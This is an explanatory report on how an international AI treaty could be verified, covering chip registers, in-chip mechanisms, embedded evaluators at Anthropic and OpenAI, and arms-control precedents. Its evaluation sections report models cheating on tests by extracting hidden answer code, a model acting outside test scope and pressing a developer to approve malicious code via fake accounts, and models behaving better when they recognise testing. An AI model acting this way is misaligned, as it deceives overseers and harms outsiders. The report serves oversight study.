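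*SciCheck* (2026) points out that inspectors can check a training run by repeating a short stretch of it. If the developer has saved the stretch's exact starting weights and the order of the data, repeating a few steps should give the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences. The developer has to fix these records before knowing which stretch the inspectors will choose. Repeating the whole run would not prove much, because two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights.

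*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record all data entering or leaving a data centre so that later changes to the record can be detected. A device on the cables would compute a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, so they would not learn the company's secrets. Later they could pick some hashes at random and demand the matching data, which computers in a secure facility would check against the work the company had declared.

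If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are. For the seven-hour run at the largest site, where *f* is about 0.08%, the chance would be about 92% if every record represented the same amount of computing. That is high enough to worry someone planning to cheat, and checking a few thousand more records would raise it further.

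This system exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively little for parts. The device is meant to stop the operator of a secret training run from getting the results out without declaring them, but it would not detect the run directly. It works only if inspectors also watch the building for other connections.

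The secure facility is a greater obstacle, because American and Chinese officials would both have to trust its computers not to leak a company's code or data or give a false result. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides could guard, which seems more realistic than a large shared data centre.

### Mechanisms inside the chips

Chips that could send data about themselves would reduce the need for inspectors on site. A chip could, for instance, confirm its rough location by responding to a signal from a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was no longer there, though it would not identify the building the chip was in.

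The chip would sign its answer with a secret key, so that no other device could answer for it. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. The feature would require new chips or an extra processor beside old ones, and millions of existing chips would lack it for years.

More ambitious designs would check what the chips compute. A chip could keep a protected log of the programs it runs, or a secure processor next to it could compare its memory with the declared job. A sealed case could destroy the chip if someone tried to tamper with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But in June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari wrote that tamper-proof readings still needed development.

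Parts of the technology are already common. Many chips will not start with unauthorised software, and some Nvidia chips can keep data hidden from the computer's owner. These features protect customers from hackers, but under a treaty they would have to withstand a government that owned the chip and had years to take it apart. Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips for such flaws, which found none sufficient by itself against a highly capable opponent. Their gateway avoids this problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment through simple optical splitters.

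Baker and colleagues think features inside chips could eventually give the most precise evidence of any method. These features could also become dangerous if the same feature could both report on a chip and switch it off. The paper recommends requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Training over many sites and with better algorithms

All these methods become harder to use if a developer spreads a training run over several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as much computing power as one with 100,000, although they lose some of it to slower connections. Inspectors who checked only the largest data centres would miss these smaller sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports that programs that detect training become less accurate when a developer divides the work between cloud companies, because each company sees only part of it.

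Inspectors could compare records from different sites and limit the connections between them. With a nearly complete register of chips, they would also know about most of the smaller sites. But if the register covered ten million chips and missed one in a thousand, the missing 10,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, provided that somebody could bring them together or connect them well enough.

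Better algorithms create a different problem by reducing the computing a job needs. If they improve threefold each year, as the draft treaty assumes, a job that takes 1,000 chips a month to finish today would take 37 chips a month to finish three years from now. The register and the sensors couldn't prevent this even if they worked perfectly, because they measure only how much computing someone did.

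For the same reason, Baker and colleagues treat the choice of a rule as a separate question from whether inspectors can verify it. An inspectorate might correctly certify that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP even though the resulting model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. Finding that out would require testing the model.

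## Can inspectors verify what companies say about their models and research?

Besides monitoring chips, a body overseeing frontier AI would have to check what a model can do and tends to do, how the company tested it, which safeguards are running, which incidents have occurred, and whether anyone is doing research that the rules forbid. Checking these things requires different kinds of access, and companies resist some kinds much more than others.

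| Claim | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|
| What a model can do | Many queries, a version without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning |
| What it would do if nobody were watching | The weights and internal workings, earlier versions from training, and records of real use |
| How the company tested it | Test code, full results, and interviews with the staff who ran the tests |
| Which safeguards are running | Monitoring records, and permission to try to defeat the safeguards |
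| Which incidents have occurred | Raw logs, internal messages, interviews and protected whistleblowers |
| Whether forbidden research is under way | Code, research plans and records of experiments; for a secret project, informants and intelligence |

### What testers can learn from a model

Querying a model is the least intrusive form of access. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before OpenAI released it to the public. OpenAI provided a version without some of the usual safeguards, because testers might otherwise mistake a refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. It also provided the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

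METR tried to estimate the longest software task Sol could complete, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based that judgment partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

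The Hugging Face break-in, another attempt to cheat on a test, became public about three weeks later. METR had identified the tendency to cheat, but no test of the finished model could have shown how carelessly OpenAI would run its own tests.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument more generally. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems work against their developers, points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a model might start an unauthorised copy of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model, which a tester cannot learn by asking the model questions.

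Models that notice they are being tested may also behave better than they would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches this behaviour would probably catch worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

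The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has already run into this problem. It tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately allowed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model pressed a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised they were being tested.

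Inspectors also need enough runs to catch rare behaviour. At a rate of 9 in 43, a tester who ran the exercise only five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in a thousand runs. An inspectorate would therefore need a lot of compute, and its own well-isolated computers, since a test without safeguards can itself cause an incident. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

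### Finding incidents in a company's records

A company may not know about all its own incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three cases of Claude models getting into outsiders' systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

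In this case, an outsider's request for raw records exposed a gap in the company's list of incidents before the outsider had read any of the records. A monitoring body that accepted the list would have learned of three incidents instead of four, even though nobody was trying to mislead it.

There are also too many transcripts for inspectors to check by hand. The first stage of the wider scan flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic used Claude to review. Six people working 1,800 hours a year would need about fourteen years to review them at one minute each. Inspectors would have to use AI as well, preferably a model from a different developer, and check samples of its work themselves.

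Logs also contain little evidence of what managers knew or which warnings they ignored, so inspectors would need internal messages and interviews. Staff may say little if their employer is listening or can find out who talked. A protected channel for whistleblowers helps, and it costs much less than checks that involve computers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show

AI companies gave outsiders considerably more access in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. It is encouraging for an international body that four competitors gave the same outsider access they would not give one another, although METR is a small American nonprofit that the companies already knew.

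In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and Sam Altman followed with a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic was the first to begin, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

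A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each of which has a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these tasks, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of all four.

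| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of the company's risk staff | Anthropic cannot veto a report, but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
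| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | As above, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
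| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.)

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz both find that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily, but considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work than to an outside check.

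Two of OpenAI's restrictions would be serious problems for a public inspectorate. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can't publish the results, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was internal. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full findings and could act on them, but nobody outside OpenAI's own institutions would know whether it had.

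The other restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell the evaluators only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over the publication of facts that employees know but haven't written down. To partly offset this, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

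Transluce will also publish which requests OpenAI declined, and METR can comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. These rights are useful because a reader who knows that a company withheld its monitoring records can give less weight to the verdict on its monitoring. If the omission went unreported, it would look as if the inspectors had checked the records and found no problems.

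The weakest point of all these arrangements is that the companies granted the access and can withdraw it. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks, and the details of a follow-up planned for 2027 are not final. OpenAI also has to approve Transluce's embedded staff, although Transluce takes no payment from the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and its people are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

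Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms. Giving up the veto over publication was a real improvement, but the point about revocation still stands. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners over inconvenient findings, because the law requires their presence. The European Commission's right to evaluate models has a similar legal basis, but its evaluators do not yet work inside a laboratory every day. Ideally, a supranational body would have both the Commission's legal right to evaluate models and on-site access like METR's.

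### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's published reviews give some idea of what outsiders can conclude. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. The three METR researchers worked under older terms than those of October. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked publication. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

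Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is fairly tentative. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. But it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if they did. It also admits that its models may recognize when they are being tested more often than it believes.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker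 than the public evidence suggested.

METR could not rule out misalignment because finding no evidence of it is reassuring only if the search would have detected it. A reviewer who reads only a company's account can spot weak arguments in it, but not evidence that the company overlooked. An argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities stops holding as the models improve. If METR is right about why the risk was low in July 2026, the same conclusion about a much more capable model would need far better evidence from training records and monitoring.

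Deeper access in the autumn led to a sharper disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This claim matters most for recursive self-improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's text. The company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it thought its estimate of just under two was probably too high, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

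This is a good example of what an inspector adds. Anthropic's public statement was not false, so a law against false statements would not have applied. Someone had to read both versions and have permission to describe how they differed.

Reviews can also have a modest influence on what a company claims, without a fine or a court. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise its public report to match.

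### Whether anyone is doing forbidden research

Companies invite evaluators to examine work they are willing to disclose. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban some research, so inspectors would have the harder task of finding work that companies might hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban or make violations less likely. Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, leaves open which research governments should ban.

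Research is harder to detect than a large training run because it needs little equipment. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Barnett found that developers had produced about half of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. A researcher could therefore make such discoveries on a cluster too small for the draft treaty's register.

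Two things make it easier to verify what companies say about their research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers usually have to test promising ideas at a larger scale, which inspectors are more likely to notice. The number of people who can advance frontier AI research is also small, plausibly in the tens of thousands.

Scher divides the methods into four groups:

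- Eight are for secret projects. They include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Auditors could work there full time, researchers could register their plans in advance, and an AI system could read all the code and report only possible violations.
- Five are for chips that inspectors already monitor. The most useful is probably to review the code of every sizeable training run for methods that nobody had published before the ban. Someone who made a discovery on a small hidden cluster could then not use it openly on a large one.
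- Three aim to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher acknowledges that this is prevention more than verification.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which both already exist, would probably be the best way to find secret projects. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's whole family.

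This method is likely to expose large secret projects, but its main weakness is that it can miss small ones. If each member of a secret project independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people has a 98% chance of exposure within the year, while a project with ten people has only an 18% chance. AI systems are starting to do the work of researchers, so future projects may need far fewer people, and AI systems cannot defect to another country as human researchers can. Scher warns that once AI can do most of the research, a secret project needs only compute.

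The proposal assumes that governments would already have located nearly all the world's significant clusters of AI chips, which is necessary for the third group of methods to work well. It also assumes that organisations likely to do forbidden research would declare themselves. Scher also expects a criminal ban to reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

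Even the upper figure would make a large difference. If progress fell in proportion to effort, the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that the draft treaty assumes would take ten years instead of one. Over a thirty-year halt, the compute needed for a given model would still fall 27-fold, so a run that once took 10^24 FLOP would take less than 4 × 10^22. Governments would have to lower the limits, but the change would be slow enough for them to keep up. This calculation fails if AI systems replace the researchers who quit.

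Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify such restrictions and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Secret data centres are the hardest problem, and several of the technical methods need years of development. A government could misuse the less technical methods, such as monitoring software, informants and search warrants, to suppress legitimate research or persecute its critics. The research ban would therefore be the most intrusive part of the treaty to verify, and the results would be the least certain.

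### Protecting secrets during an inspection

The access that inspectors need to find violations could also let rivals copy a company's discoveries. Companies have a strong case for withholding some information, because publishing it would be dangerous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. If the evidence shows how to make AI research go faster, even supporters of a halt should want it to stay unpublished.

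But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just the narrow categories it announced in October, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures. Readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it. METR tried to mitigate this by publishing a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. An international body could go further and show the full evidence to experts from several countries, who would confirm or dispute the verdict without publishing the details. The group would have to stay small because each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

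Ordinary precautions would deal with many of the remaining worries about trade secrets. OpenAI's protocols include a secure environment on its own premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods, which make it harder for evaluators to take what they learn straight to a competitor. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

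Theft of the weights is a more serious danger, because a thief could run the model at once. But inspectors don't need a copy of the weights. METR's team uses Anthropic's laptops and Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices, so the weights can stay where they are. To study a model's internal workings, inspectors can send their programs to the company's computers and take away only the results. Scher doubts that corporate security could stop a well-resourced state even now, so keeping inspectors out would remove only one of several routes to the weights.

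Governments that distrust each other would want stronger guarantees. A company could hand inspectors a weaker or better-behaved model than the one it uses, and inspectors could secretly copy what they were testing. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved. This environment could confirm that the weights match those in use without revealing them to the inspector. Simple versions should be available soon, but they raise the same doubts as other security features inside chips.

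An AI system that both sides trusted could also read confidential code and report only whether the code broke a rule. This would be the neatest solution, but both sides would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the reviewer, that clever wording in the code could not fool it, and that it had no reason of its own to hide a violation. Current models do not meet that standard, as the incidents of 2026 show.

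Military work is the hardest to inspect. A test of an army's model might reveal which weapons it controls or what information it contains about weaknesses in foreign networks, and no government would give that to a rival. One compromise is to inspect the general-purpose model before the army adapts it, and not the military version. Inspectors would learn roughly how capable the system was, but not what further training had added. Scher suggests that officials from a researcher's own country could oversee interviews, and that an international judge accepted by the host country could approve search warrants.

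These remedies work only for projects that a government admits to having. OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluators examine what the companies show them, and neither arrangement would help inspectors find a defence ministry's secret laboratory. For that, they would again have to rely on informants, intelligence and the search for missing chips.

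## How inspection bodies have performed in nuclear, chemical and biological arms control

International inspectors have been checking governments' weapons programmes for more than sixty years, so their record is the best evidence on whether an AI inspectorate could find a secret laboratory. It is also evidence on what happens after inspectors find a violation, since detection alone does not stop it.

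However, the evidence is limited because only a few cases are well documented, and most of those are famous because something went wrong. The record doesn't show which governments obeyed the rules because they feared inspectors, or which ones cheated without being caught, so nobody can work out what share of violations inspectors catch. Inspections can also look more successful in less famous cases. South Africa, for example, secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and let inspectors check its account of its nuclear material, which they found to be consistent.

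### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the agency's evidence into what a state reports, what inspectors collect themselves, and other information, such as news reports and tips from other governments. Analysts compare these roughly once a year, so a state that lies in its declaration has to keep the lie consistent with evidence it does not control.

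Each facility lists its material by type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors then calculate how much is unaccounted for:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount measured should be zero, but nobody can measure liquids and powders perfectly. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% error would be 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and equipment to reveal tampering, and install cameras that record between visits. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, they also compare each plant with the design the state submitted, to check that nobody has misused it.

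The IAEA (2025) carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, a site with 1,000 chips might need a visit every week or two. An AI inspectorate making 3,000 visits a year could cover only about 58 such sites weekly or 115 fortnightly.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site and at undeclared sites elsewhere. The inspectors did their job correctly, but in practice the job was to check the material Iraq had declared.

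Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light only after the country lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. An Iraqi defector and American intelligence helped them decide where to look, and in June they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work the following month. Inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to turn its declared reactor fuel into a bomb before inspectors could react.

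With these stronger powers, inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme during the 1990s. In March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revival. The United States did not believe the inspectors and invaded less than two weeks later. American search teams then found no revived programme either.

The IAEA's members responded to the failure of the 1980s by approving an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. According to an IAEA leaflet, a state that accepts it must report on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, as well as on its research and its exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples elsewhere. These rights would have let them inspect the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

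Joining the Additional Protocol is voluntary. The IAEA reports that 144 states had it in force by June 2025, while 191 had a basic safeguards agreement. Even with the extra access the Protocol gives inspectors, the IAEA takes a long time to establish that a country has nothing hidden. According to a June 2026 EU statement, the agency had reached this broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

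### Catching North Korea without stopping it

Inspectors did much better in North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA took samples from the equipment and the waste. One form of plutonium decays into americium, so inspectors could estimate the date of separation from the ratio of the two. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, which suggested that it had more than it admitted. American satellite photographs then pointed to two hidden waste sites.

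In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect those sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported the country to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the known plutonium programme, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty a month later and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

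The inspectors had thus given the world thirteen years' warning. Governments used the time to delay North Korea's programme but could not end it. The inspectors returned in 2007 and had to leave again in 2009. The agency now monitors the country mostly by satellite, and the EU (2026) cites the agency's findings of expanded enrichment at Kangson and a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

### Iran, before and after the bombing

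Iran's secret nuclear programme became public in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed two undeclared sites. After inspectors investigated, the IAEA found Iran in violation and reported it to the Security Council, and sanctions helped bring Iran into negotiations (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Lawfare). Under the resulting nuclear deal, which took effect in 2016, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018.

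The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is probably the best example of inspection and enforcement working together, and it lasted about two years. President Trump, who considered the limits too weak and the inspections inadequate, withdrew the United States while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. A change of government in one powerful country was enough to undo an agreement that inspectors could verify.

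Iran then exceeded the limits and reduced the inspectors' access. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so inspectors could no longer visit undeclared places, but they could still measure the declared uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the stock contained about 264 kg of the isotope needed for a bomb. The agency treats 25 kg as enough for one weapon, so Iran could have made about ten weapons after enriching the material further.

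On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on the 13th, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the attacks on the 22nd. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

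In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped until a visit to the Bushehr power station in early June.

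The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that month that inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning the unbroken record of where the material was (IAEA, 2026). Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but could not show what the vehicles carried. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November the agency still did not know exactly where the newly declared plant was.

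The latest IAEA Board meeting, on 19 November, did not resolve the dispute over inspections in Iran. Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Bushehr was the only place inspected in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran replied that inspections of the bombed sites would help its enemies plan another attack.

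This argument obviously serves Iran's interests, and the IAEA maintains that Iran's duty to accept inspections continued after the bombing. But the argument would also apply to AI. The Institute's draft treaty permits military force as a last resort, so a government that feared an attack would have a reason not to register its most important data centre.

### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

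The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had the most measurable success. It enforces a ban that took effect in 1997, and its inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the entire stockpile that members had declared. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Unlike the nuclear treaty, the chemical ban applies to the great powers, and both the United States and Russia let foreign inspectors watch them destroy their weapons.

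This achievement concerns declared weapons. To look for hidden ones, a member can request a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, with only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it, so a suspected country and a few allies cannot block it. The Institute's draft treaty is much weaker on this point because of its American and Chinese vetoes.

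No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and none appears to have done so since. A government that demands an inspection may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return. The right to request an inspection might still deter some violations, but nobody can tell how many. An AI agency could avoid part of this problem by choosing some sites at random, so that no government had to accuse another.

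Syria's case shows how much a state can hide by making a false declaration. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW oversaw their removal and destruction despite a civil war. But further chemical attacks followed, and inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. A joint OPCW-UN investigation blamed the Syrian government for a 2017 sarin attack, and Russia then vetoed renewal of its mandate in the Security Council.

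In 2018 the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its investigators also blamed the Syrian air force, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. This was a mild penalty for using nerve agents, and the Syrian Network for Human Rights notes that Syria remained a member with the same duties. Stronger measures would have had to come from the Security Council, where Russia protected its ally.

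After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited OPCW inspectors into Syria. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* refers to evidence of nerve agent at a site that Syria had never declared. By January 2026 the OPCW had restored a continuous presence in the country, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August. Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, reports for the Syrian state news agency that the destruction of the first chemical missile followed in November. Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete,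 but they could not settle the matter until a government cooperated.

Wasil also discusses Russia, which the United States accused in 2024 of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. The OPCW did not open a formal investigation. At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts analysed samples from the front line and confirmed that they contained tear gas, which the convention forbids in warfare, but they did not assign blame. Russia had already lost its seat on the Executive Council in a 2023 election. Wasil concludes that enforcement is hardest when a major power is involved, and the Syrian and Russian cases both support this.

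### Biological weapons, with no inspectors at all

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. As *Verification methods for international AI agreements* explains, members are supposed to resolve suspicions through consultation and cooperation. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's founders, secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

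In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but no international inspector had the right to visit the city. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

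The Soviet biological weapons programme gives reason to doubt plans that rely on whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked on it at its height. If the average was 20,000 from 1975 to 1989, one senior defection in those fourteen years would be a rate of one per 280,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 staff would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year. If each member had a 2% chance of reporting it in that year, the chance of exposure would be 98%. AI researchers can usually travel and change jobs more easily than Soviet scientists could, but a government might take those freedoms away from people on a military project.

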